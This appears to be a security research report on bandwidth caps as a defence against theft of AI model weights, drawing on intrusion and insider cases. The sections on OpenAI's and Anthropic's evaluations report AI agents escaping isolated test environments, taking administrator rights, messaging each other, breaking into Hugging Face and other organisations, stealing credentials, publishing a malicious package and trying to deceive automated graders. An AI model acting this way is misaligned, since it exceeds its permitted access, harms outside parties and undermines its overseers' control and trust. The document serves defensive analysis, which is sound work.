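The table omits a 14-minute transfer because responding takes far longer. A one-day transfer is almost as hard to stop. The four-week cap would stop three in four average intruders but only about one in seven spies. To stop nine in ten spies, the developer of the 1.05 TB model would have to limit output to about 2.6 GB a day. These odds are probably still too favourable to the defender, because they exclude spies who were never detected.

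### From break-in to theft

Other statistics measure how fast attackers move. A summary by Palo Alto Networks, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), puts the time from break-in to data theft in the fastest attacks at 72 minutes, down from nearly five hours the year before.

CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to a second. For criminals it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reported that in one of CrowdStrike's cases, data began to leave within four minutes of the break-in.

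These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Their fastest cases show what is possible but are not typical. The figures also measure only how soon a theft can start and exclude the time needed to move something as large as a model's weights.

Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike both attribute part of the increase in speed to AI. AI can help an attacker find weaknesses, write malicious software and carry out many steps at once, but it cannot send data faster than the cable allows. If AI cut the 72 minutes to zero, a theft that needed another 28 days to transfer the data would finish only 0.2 percent sooner.

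Faster break-ins still hurt the defender, who loses most of the time to catch the intruder before the transfer begins. Without a cap, a fast intruder could break in and take the whole model within an hour and a half. A cap slows the transfer, which then makes up nearly all the time available for detection. AI might also help an attacker find a way out that the cap does not cover, much as OpenAI's agents found unintended ways out of a closed test environment.

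### OpenAI's agents before July 2026

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Some tasks may have been impossible, and many agents looked for answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks. The agents reached the internet and left each other messages through an internal service that supplied software packages.

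OpenAI had several chances to notice. Agents first reached the internet through this service on 26 May, and an internal team observed forbidden internet access around the same time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service to communicate and move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

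The agents then kept their access until the service crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a serious intrusion, so they took the service offline. The first alert had come within a day, but OpenAI took nine days to recognise what had happened. D runs until someone has understood the alert, so in this case it was nine days.

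OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been running for less than two days, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. A thief who lost a capped connection might likewise return through another flaw, with part of the weights already stolen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

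From there, agents looked for test answers on Hugging Face and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not notice at the time. Its next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access. That alert was about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems that day, not about Hugging Face.

Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with detection as well as steal data. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also solved one of the test's tasks three minutes before the shutdown began.

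A thief with a 10 Gbit/s line could have copied the 1.05 TB model almost 24 times in those five and a half hours. Under the four-week cap, the thief could have copied 8.7 GB, or 0.8 percent of the weights, in the same time.

The response continued after the first shutdowns. After midnight, OpenAI deleted an administrator account that the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down the activity of the models involved, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. For a capped transfer, R would include only the time until data stopped leaving.

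OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service, so OpenAI would probably have learned of the connection even without the 19 July alert.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to review the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July. The June decision not to stop the test and the response of 19 July fall outside that period, so we have only OpenAI's own account of when they happened.

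### How long Hugging Face took

Hugging Face detected and responded to its intrusion faster. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) puts their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Detection and response together therefore took 2.4 days, consistent with the company's "roughly two and a half days", quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian, 2026).

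How those days divide between D and R is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, describes detecting and responding to the intrusion "earlier this week". Both could be true if the first signals came on Saturday and people understood them only later. noze reports that several monitoring tools reacted during the attack, but nobody connected the signals or gave them a high enough priority.

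The timing may have mattered, because the attack fell almost entirely within the kind of 64-hour weekend gap that Schwartau described. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also used language models in its investigation, and they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to a public model on its own computers. A developer that expects AI to shorten its response should therefore test its chosen model on real attack commands in advance.

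A cap would have done little to protect Hugging Face's data. One of the stolen files was 731 MB, which would take 28 minutes to send under the four-week cap, and the credentials were far smaller.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models attacked three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found the incidents only because it went looking for them. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open without either knowing. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

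The earliest incidents date from April. After OpenAI disclosed its own case on 21 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It informed the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

The response was quick, but detection took 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April the first incident happened. The records contained the necessary evidence all along. A similar weekly review might have found the first incident within seven days, and Anthropic acknowledges that real-time log monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

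The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. In one attack, Claude had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

During a test, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it within about an hour, but by then 15 computers had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

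### Observed speeds and three transfer times

The table checks each incident against the condition D + R < T, assuming that a theft of the 1.05 TB model had begun with the first unauthorised activity. The percentages give the share of the weights that would have left under the four-week cap.

| Incident | Observed D + R | 14-minute transfer | One-day transfer | Four-week transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
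| PyPI removes the malicious package | About 1 hour | Too late | In time | In time (0.15% gone) |
| Hugging Face cuts off the agents | 2.4 days | Too late | Too late | In time (9% gone) |
| OpenAI takes its package service offline, 5 July | 9 days | Too late | Too late | In time (32% gone) |
| OpenAI begins to stop the tests, 19 July | 11.7 days | Too late | Too late | In time (42% gone) |
| Anthropic stops its tests | 12 to 16 weeks | Too late | Too late | Too late |

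The four-week cap would have given the defender enough time in four of the five cases. If compressing the weights let the thief finish the transfer in four days, both of OpenAI's responses would have come too late.

A second table shows which combinations of detection time and response time succeed in general. The one-minute response time represents an automatic cut-off, 5.6 hours is how long OpenAI took to respond on 19 July, and two days is the response time the Wall Street Journal reported for Hugging Face. The last two detection times are Mandiant's medians for all intrusions and for espionage.

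| Detection time | R = 1 minute | R = 1 hour | R = 5.6 hours | R = 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Stops all three | Stops one-day and four-week | Stops one-day and four-week | Stops four-week only |
| 20 hours | Stops one-day and four-week | Stops one-day and four-week | Stops four-week only | Stops four-week only |
| 14 days | Stops four-week only | Stops four-week only | Stops four-week only | Stops four-week only |
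| 122 days | Stops none | Stops none | Stops none | Stops none |

In these examples, response time changes the outcome only when detection takes less than a day.

The laboratory incidents may make defenders look slower than they would be at protecting weights, because labs may not watch test environments as closely as the systems that store a model. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems.

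A spy, however, would be harder to notice than these agents were. The agents were trying to get test answers, and although some tried to deceive the automated graders, OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Their activity also crashed the service they had taken over. A spy stealing weights would try to avoid both such a crash and the kind of later activity that set off the 19 July alert.

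### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

OpenAI has since set much shorter deadlines. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when people saw a genuine alert and let the test continue.

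If monitoring flagged the theft early, a pause an hour later would interrupt a one-day transfer but come too late to stop a 14-minute one. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made this assessment after the attack, when it already knew what to look for, and it does not report a false alarm rate. The monitoring reads a model's reasoning, so it would also do little against a human thief. OpenAI's new checks for unusual volumes of outgoing data are closer to the kind of detection that would support a bandwidth cap.

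Removing people from the decision shortens R to seconds, but even a low error rate can then cause regular interruptions. If a system checks outgoing traffic once a minute and one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a theft, it would cut off the service about once a week. A developer might accept that for a test but not for a product with millions of customers. Staff may also hesitate longer before disconnecting customers than OpenAI's responders did before stopping a test.

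A cap reduces false alarms because the developer can check less often. Under the four-week cap, a thief can take only 1.6 GB in an hour, so the developer could check once an hour instead of once a minute. At the same error rate, this would produce less than one false alarm a year. A person would also have time to examine each alarm before anyone disconnects the service. With a 14-minute transfer, the developer has to choose between frequent interruptions and a high risk of losing the weights.

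## Case reports: state intrusions that went unnoticed for months or years

Mandiant's median of 122 days summarizes many espionage cases but does not describe what the spies did. Governments, investigators and one victim have published more detailed accounts of three long campaigns. In these, Russian spies broke into the software company SolarWinds, the Chinese group Volt Typhoon kept access to American infrastructure, and intruders used BRICKSTORM to spy on technology and legal firms.

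### SolarWinds, 2019–2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds at first dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but its report *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* moved the start back by at least eight months. The company never learned exactly when or how the intruders got in.

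In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They inserted the malicious code on 20 February 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in software updates from late March to early June. The intruders then removed it from the company's systems, still unnoticed. Up to 18,000 customers received an infected update, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The victims included nine federal agencies.

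The code lay dormant for up to two weeks and then disguised its traffic as Orion's own, according to the original report by the security company FireEye. FireEye found the first evidence in November 2020 and notified SolarWinds on 12 December, about 23 months after the earliest known break-in.

SolarWinds believes the intruders took files containing source code for Orion and other products, but it could not confirm the contents. They also read staff email and may have taken customer data. Among SolarWinds' customers, the intruders accessed email accounts in 27 US Attorneys' offices, according to a ChannelE2E report citing the Department of Justice.

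The first response was fast. On 13 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies in *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* to disconnect Orion immediately and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so.

Removing the intruders took much longer, and CISA had warned that it would be "highly complex and challenging". Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the worst-affected agencies to disconnect their networks from the internet, reset every password and rebuild damaged systems. SecurityWeek reported that the disconnection alone would last three to five days. The agencies then had to spend up to 60 days tightening control of administrator accounts.

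CISA gave agencies until 16 July 2021, seven months after its first order, to complete the eviction steps. In August, according to GAO, four agencies reported that they had either completed the steps or still planned to. SolarWinds took about five months to believe that the intruders had gone.

### Volt Typhoon, from 2019 or earlier

In February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies reported signs that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, which would mean it entered them by early 2019. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* lists victims in communications, energy, transport and water. The agencies had first disclosed the group's activity in May 2023, with help from industry, and learned more by investigating at the victims' sites.

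The group took very little data in that time. It mainly wanted the file where a Windows network stores its users' scrambled passwords. It probably copied this file from three servers at one victim over four years, and it copied the file twice in nine months at a second victim. In another case, it packed diagrams and documents about industrial control equipment into zip files and probably sent them out.

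Otherwise the intruders did little except study the networks and maintain their access. In some cases they may have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid triggering an alert. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, not gathering intelligence.

CISA advises victims to assume the intruders control the entire network, to disconnect it from the internet and to reset all passwords. It gives no timetable for reconnecting, because that decision depends on how confident senior managers are that the clean-up worked. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned that Chinese state groups were still seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure on several continents (CISA, 2025).

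### BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025

In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) report that intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days in cases that Google's Mandiant had handled since March 2025. The victims were law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. The researchers attribute the intrusions to groups with suspected links to China. In many cases the victim no longer had logs from the time of entry, so how the intruders got in remains unknown.

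Several victims found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. In some cases the intruders had already removed it from the live systems, so only the backups showed that it had been there.

The intruders read the email of selected people, collected login credentials and downloaded source code as zip files. Each theft could be quick. Yoder and colleagues reproduce a log in which the intruders copied a server that held a network's passwords and deleted the copy within 28 minutes.

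In one case, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had started investigating and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead, which shows why eviction can fail. Yoder and colleagues do not report how long eviction took.

### What a cap would have changed

A cap would hardly have slowed these thefts, because passwords, emails and source code are small. Under the four-week cap, a thief could send out a 1 GB archive of source code in 38 minutes, or in 13 hours using only 5 percent of the allowance.

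Some Orion customers did benefit from limits on egress. They had installed the infected update only on servers without internet access, which SolarWinds states the intruders could not have reached. A developer with paying customers cannot disconnect its servers from the internet in this way.

Model weights would have taken much longer to steal. A thief with a covert share of 5 percent can take about 1.9 GB a day under the four-week cap, so stealing the 1.05 TB model takes 560 days. BRICKSTORM intruders were discovered after 393 days on average, by which time they would have had about 70 percent of the weights. The SolarWinds intruders, and Volt Typhoon in its longest intrusions, stayed long enough to take all the weights.

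If the thief compresses the weights fourfold, which is less than experiments on small models achieved, the full theft takes 140 days. Under a cap of 1 TB a day, which is closer to what a large service needs, a thief using 5 percent of the cap can take 50 GB a day and steal even the uncompressed weights in only 21 days.

The 5 percent is an assumption, and none of the three campaigns shows how much an intruder could send unnoticed. The table therefore gives the covert share that a thief would need in order to take the whole model, for each length of stay.

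| Length of stay | Four-week cap, full weights | Four-week cap, weights compressed fourfold | 1 TB a day, full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM average (393 days) | 7.1% | 1.8% | 0.27% |
| SolarWinds (about 700 days) | 4% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Volt Typhoon (at least 5 years) | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

If an output check limited the thief to 0.5 percent of traffic, stealing the weights under the four-week cap would require both compression and a stay as long as Volt Typhoon's. Under the 1 TB cap, all three stays would be long enough even without compression.

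These figures hold only if the transfer starts on the day of the break-in, but a real thief first has to find the weights and a way to send them out. The intruders at SolarWinds spent at least nine months studying the company before their first test. Doug Bienstock of Google's threat intelligence group told Assured (2025) that the BRICKSTORM intruders also take time to learn how a network works and how to stay hidden in it. If a thief spent the first nine months of a 393-day stay on preparation, about 123 days would remain, enough to send out 22 percent of the full weights or 88 percent of the compressed ones.

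### The case against relying on a cap

A sceptic would point out that all three groups had the patience to let data trickle out. After the attack, SolarWinds planned to improve its monitoring to better detect "low and slow leaks", which suggests its earlier tools detected them poorly. The malicious code in Orion communicated with the intruders' servers for months from inside government agencies and security companies.

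A patient thief can also wait for a legitimate bulk transfer. Developers sometimes have to move a whole model, for example to a new data centre. If they use an uncapped 10 Gbit/s link, a thief who takes 5 percent of its capacity needs 4 hours 40 minutes to copy the weights.

None of the three groups is known to have done this, but they were good at imitating routine work. One BRICKSTORM intruder, for example, created an account with a name similar to that of the victim's backup account. A developer can close this gap by moving weights on encrypted storage devices, as the SL5 draft proposes for large transfers, although the devices can be stolen.

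The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that the intruders in all three campaigns obtained administrator rights, which could give a thief control of the cap itself. CISA warned that the attack on Orion, a network management tool, could give intruders access to the systems that manage network traffic. The BRICKSTORM intruders worked from network devices and from the software that controls a company's virtual servers. In some cases they also read the email of developers and system administrators, from which a thief could learn how a cap works and who can change it.

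An intruder with such access could raise the four-week cap by a tenth instead of removing it, which would release another 3.75 GB a day without taking any capacity from customers. At that rate, the full theft would take 280 days, or 70 days with fourfold compression. To notice this, the developer would have to compare traffic with a separate record of the intended limit, because the device would show all traffic as within its current setting.

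### Why weights are harder to steal quietly

A defender of caps can reply that the intruders stayed hidden for so long partly because they did so little. Volt Typhoon was almost inactive during its five years undetected, so the case is weak evidence about how long a thief who has to send data every day would go unnoticed.

The table assumes that monitoring has the same small chance of noticing a theft on each day that data leaves. It compares three thefts of a password file, roughly what Volt Typhoon did to one victim over four years, with the theft of the 1.05 TB model at a covert share of 5 percent.

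| Theft | Days on which data leaves | Chance of discovery at 1% a day | Chance of discovery at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three password files | 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Weights, 1 TB a day | 21 | 19% | 2% |
| Weights compressed fourfold, four-week cap | 140 | 76% | 13% |
| Full weights, four-week cap | 560 | 99.6% | 43% |

A defender with a 1 percent chance of discovering a theft each day would almost always discover the theft of the full weights under the four-week cap. They would almost always miss the password thefts, and would usually miss the theft under the looser cap, which takes three weeks.

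However, if the monitoring cannot recognise the thief's method, 560 days offer no more protection than three. Volt Typhoon may have escaped notice because it did so little, or because its victims could not have detected it even if it had done more.

Many of the victims had little ability to detect an intrusion. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security. Yoder and colleagues note that companies often have incomplete lists of their network devices and do not monitor them centrally. Six of the 23 federal agencies that reported to CISA after the SolarWinds attack had too few records to determine what had happened on their networks. An AI developer, by contrast, can concentrate its monitoring on the few places where weights are stored and the few exits that the cap covers.

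But better monitoring does not guarantee detection, since the SolarWinds victims included security companies. Even the 180 days of logs that CISA required of agencies still using Orion would cover only about a third of a 560-day theft.

### When the thief is still inside

Stopping a transfer can take much less time than removing the intruder. In the SolarWinds response, CISA gave agencies about a day to disconnect Orion, but evicting the intruders took months. The response time R covers only the disconnection, so a day would be fast enough in most of the cases calculated here.

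However, an AI developer cannot keep its service offline for months. Suppose it disconnects the service for five days, then reopens it while a clean-up as long as SolarWinds' continues. A thief who still has an undiscovered way in would have about 145 days before the clean-up ends. At 1.9 GB a day, the thief could take another 26 percent of the full weights in that time. With fourfold compression, the thief could take the whole model, even starting again from nothing.

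The thief would have to do this while investigators were looking for it, but the BRICKSTORM copy that stayed silent for months shows that an intruder may wait until the investigation ends. GAO warned that the Russian intruders might also still have hidden access to the networks of agencies and companies that thought they had left. A developer that reopens its service could therefore set a much lower cap for the first months and raise it as it becomes more confident that the intruder is gone.

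### What the cases cannot settle

Like Mandiant's dwell times, these three cases cover only intrusions that somebody found. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep discovering traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years, so the true average stay may be longer than 393 days. The reported durations for SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon are also minimums, since investigators can only count from the earliest surviving trace.

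There is also an opposite bias, toward long intrusions, because governments and security companies write long reports about intrusions that lasted for years but seldom about those that a victim stopped within an hour. The three campaigns show that state intruders can stay hidden for one to five years, but not how often they do.

The cases also do not show how well a cap would work, because none of these intruders had to get terabytes of data past a limit designed to protect model weights. SolarWinds could not determine what was in the files it believes it lost. To estimate the covert share, a developer could run a dummy-file test at 1.9 GB a day for several months without warning the security team.

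## Case reports: storage devices and stolen keys

The spies in those three campaigns worked remotely, so everything they stole had to pass over a network. The four-week cap doesn't slow a thief who carries the weights out on a storage device, or one who uses a stolen key to unlock a copy the cap doesn't cover.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

Joshua Schulte was a software developer at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which breaks into foreign computers. In April 2016 the CIA discovered that he had given himself administrator rights over a project he no longer worked on. His superiors warned him and ordered that all the developers be stripped of such rights, but he had already secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers.

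According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he used that session on 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, to restore his access rights, break into the backups and copy the entire archive of the centre's tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. By 5 May he had sent the stolen files from his home computer to WikiLeaks and wiped the computer's drives.

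The CIA learned of the theft on 7 March 2017, 321 days after it happened, because WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that the thief took between 180 GB and 34 TB. The range is wide because the agency did not monitor what users did on the network. The report adds that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and nobody had published the files, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss".

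The low estimate, 180 GB, is 17 percent of the size of the 1.05 TB example model, and the high estimate, 34 TB, is 32 times its size. A thief could fit the whole model in 180 GB by compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter, or 151 GB. The true amount is probably closer to the low estimate, because Schulte copied the files in one day. A portable drive that writes 500 MB a second can store 180 GB in six minutes but would take 19 hours to store 34 TB.

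The Department of Justice does not explain how the files got from the office to his home. A storage device is the most likely explanation, because the CIA's investigators found that the network had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives.

### Harold Martin and Edward Snowden

Harold Martin worked for at least seven contractors at several US government agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he admitted stealing classified documents from the late 1990s until August 2016 and keeping them in his home and car.

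Investigators seized computers, external drives, optical discs and USB sticks that held at least 50 TB, according to the U.S. court filing *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016). That figure covers everything on the devices, though it is often taken as the amount the defendant stole. At the time of the filing, investigators had not yet worked out how much of the data came from the government. If only 2 percent did, he still took about as much data as the 1.05 TB model contains.

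The NSA learned about Martin from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. He had sent cryptic Twitter messages to its researchers, who worked out who he was and alerted the agency, Fortune (2019) reported, citing Politico. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest* also credits the tip rather than the agency's own vigilance.

Edward Snowden, another NSA contractor, began mass downloads of classified files on 12 July 2012. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he used ordinary download tools that the NSA kept on its network for administrators. He also searched colleagues' network drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. Another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. He took the files to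 Hong Kong, and the public disclosures began in June 2013.

The committee did not interview Snowden or question his co-workers directly. A commentator at Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's published summary one-sided and contemptuous of fact. The date of the first mass download comes from an NSA timeline, so it depends less on the committee's opinion of Snowden.

The committee counts more than 1.5 million documents in Snowden's case but gives no size in bytes. In Martin's case, the government estimated that a gigabyte holds about 10,000 pages. At that rate, Snowden's documents would take up about 1.5 TB if they averaged ten pages each.

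| Thief | Amount taken | Compared with the 1.05 TB model | Time from first known theft to discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | 180 GB to 34 TB | 0.17 to 32 times | 321 days | WikiLeaks published the files |
| Martin | Unknown part of at least 50 TB | Up to about 48 times | Nearly two decades | Kaspersky alerted the NSA, according to press reports |
| Snowden | Over 1.5 million documents | About 1.4 times, at ten pages each | About 11 months | Newspapers published the files |

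All three thefts came to light because the thief contacted outsiders. A spy who passed the files to a government would avoid this, so these times probably understate how long a quiet theft can go unnoticed.

A drive that writes 500 MB a second can copy the 1.05 TB model in 35 minutes. If a guard needs five minutes to reach the machine, the mean detection time must be 13 minutes or less for a 90 percent chance of interrupting the copy. Once the copy is complete, the only chance to stop the thief is on the way out of the building.

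### How a strict cap creates more drives

A bandwidth cap can make this kind of theft easier if large transfers have to travel on storage devices, as the SL5 draft requires. This rule is in the part of the draft called *Isolation of System Components*, which also bans direct network connections between enclaves. It calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" for the drives but does not specify them.

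Drives containing weights could then become common. A courier who carries one 1.05 TB drive a day moves 28 times as much data in four weeks as the cap allows. *Security Architecture Overview*, another part of the draft, suggests that sites training a model together could exchange weight updates daily on physical media. If ten sites each sent a drive to a central site every day and received one back, they would make 7,300 deliveries a year. If just one delivery in 10,000 went missing, the developer would still lose a drive about every 16 months.

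Frequent deliveries also make an extra drive less conspicuous. A guard is likely to ask about a drive if one leaves the building only once a year, but may only check that the paperwork looks right if 20 leave every day. The developer therefore needs to give each drive a serial number, record who has it and confirm that it arrived. These records would not reveal a copy made along the way, because the original drive would still arrive on time. Encryption protects against such a copy unless the thief also has the key.

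### Defences against theft on a drive

**Two-person access.** The SL5 draft requires two-person supervision in areas that hold protected information and two approvals for critical operations on the weights. These rules could have hindered Schulte, who acted after his colleagues had gone. But two approvals add little protection if one person can give both. Snowden obtained his colleagues' credentials, and the CIA's developers shared administrator passwords. Giving each person a physical security key makes it harder for one person to give both approvals, but two people can still collude, and the second person may not understand what the first is doing.

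A developer can disable USB ports or allow only registered drives. It can also replace desktop computers with thin clients, which display a desktop running on a remote server. NSA Hawaii was halfway through this change when Snowden worked there. However, an administrator may be able to re-enable a port, just as Schulte restored his own rights. Someone with physical access can also remove a drive from a server, and the staff who prepare authorised transfers need a working port.

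**Searches.** Guards can search people as they leave, no matter how quickly a thief copied the data. Searching is difficult because storage devices are tiny, as prosecutors pointed out in Martin's case. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB.

Suppose a search finds a hidden device one time in five. A thief who needs a single trip has an 80 percent chance of success. If port controls limited each copy to 64 GB, the thief would need 17 trips to take the full weights, and the chance of success would fall to about 2 percent. If the weights were compressed to 151 GB, the thief would need only three trips and would have a 51 percent chance. Searches therefore work much better when another control limits how much a thief can carry per trip.

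The strongest defence is to make a stolen copy useless by ensuring that only approved hardware can read the weights. In the SL5 design, the weights stay encrypted in storage and on the way to the AI processor, which decrypts them internally. The processor encrypts data again before sending it to any part of the computer that an ordinary program can read. Someone who copied the storage drives would get only encrypted data.

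According to the same draft, current commercial processors do not fully provide this. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, memory protection depends partly on a secure area in the computer's main processor. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. An attacker may also be able to extract data by combining several authorised operations that are harmless individually. New hardware protections take years to develop, according to the draft, so a developer cannot add them quickly after discovering a threat.

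Background checks can reduce the number of people who would try such a theft, but their value depends on how thoroughly investigators do them. Snowden passed a review in 2011 in which investigators never tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. Martin held security clearances for many years while he stole documents. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require full access to its weights, so a developer can instead reduce the number of people who can copy them.

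### Stolen credentials and signing keys

The second route around a bandwidth cap begins with the theft of a signing key, which is much smaller than a model. Online services use signing keys to approve the digital passes that prove who someone is. A thief with the key can forge passes without knowing anyone's password, and can therefore act as any user the key covers, rather than just the one user whose password was stolen.

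In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to break into email accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, describes the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in its checks, access tokens signed with the key also opened the email accounts of companies and governments. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

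| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since first known access |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | First known access to email accounts | 0 |
| 15 June | The State Department notices unusual access | 31 |
| 16 June | The State Department contacts Microsoft | 32 |
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the key | 40 |
| 27 June | Microsoft has also cleared stored data that could keep forged passes valid | 43 |

Detection took 31 days and the response another nine. Detection may have taken longer, because the start date Microsoft published relied on logs that Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days. Under the four-week cap, a thief who began a transfer on the first day and used the full allowance would have finished three days before anyone noticed.

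The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert for that log. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but they investigated anyway. The board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs by default at no extra charge.

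Nobody knows when or how the group stole the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key while the company was creating it. Microsoft thinks the key probably came from a break-in between April and August 2021 but has no specific evidence for this. If that is right, the group had the key for about two years before its first known use, and the theft of the key never set off an alarm.

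Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, just before that break-in. It delayed the retirement, then stopped replacing consumer signing keys after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that the old key was still active. Regular replacement would have limited how long the group could use a stolen key, though it would not have prevented the theft of a newer one.

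For model weights, the effect of a stolen credential depends on what it permits:

- A customer's credential lets the thief ask the model questions at the customer's expense but does not give access to the weights.
- A credential that can read the weights saves the thief from having to break into the storage system. The weights still have to pass through the cap, so the transfer time T stays the same.
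- A credential that can change the cap, approve a bulk transfer or copy the weights to an uncapped site can reduce T to minutes.

If one signing key covered accounts for customers, research staff and the equipment that enforces the cap, a thief who stole it could choose to access the equipment. The developer can prevent this by using a separate key for each kind of account. Microsoft also meant to separate consumer and business accounts, but a flaw in its software undid the separation, so a developer would have to test that each system rejects passes signed with the wrong key.

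### Stolen decryption keys

Stolen decryption keys are a different problem because developers may keep encrypted copies of the weights in backups, at a cloud partner or on drives in transit. These copies are safe as long as no thief has the key, so developers may store them where the bandwidth cap doesn't apply or guard them less closely than the working copies.

A thief can then copy the encrypted file, which takes 14 minutes over an uncapped 10 Gbit/s link, and steal the key afterward. The key is typically 32 bytes long, so sending it takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second even under the four-week cap. A person can also write it on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits.

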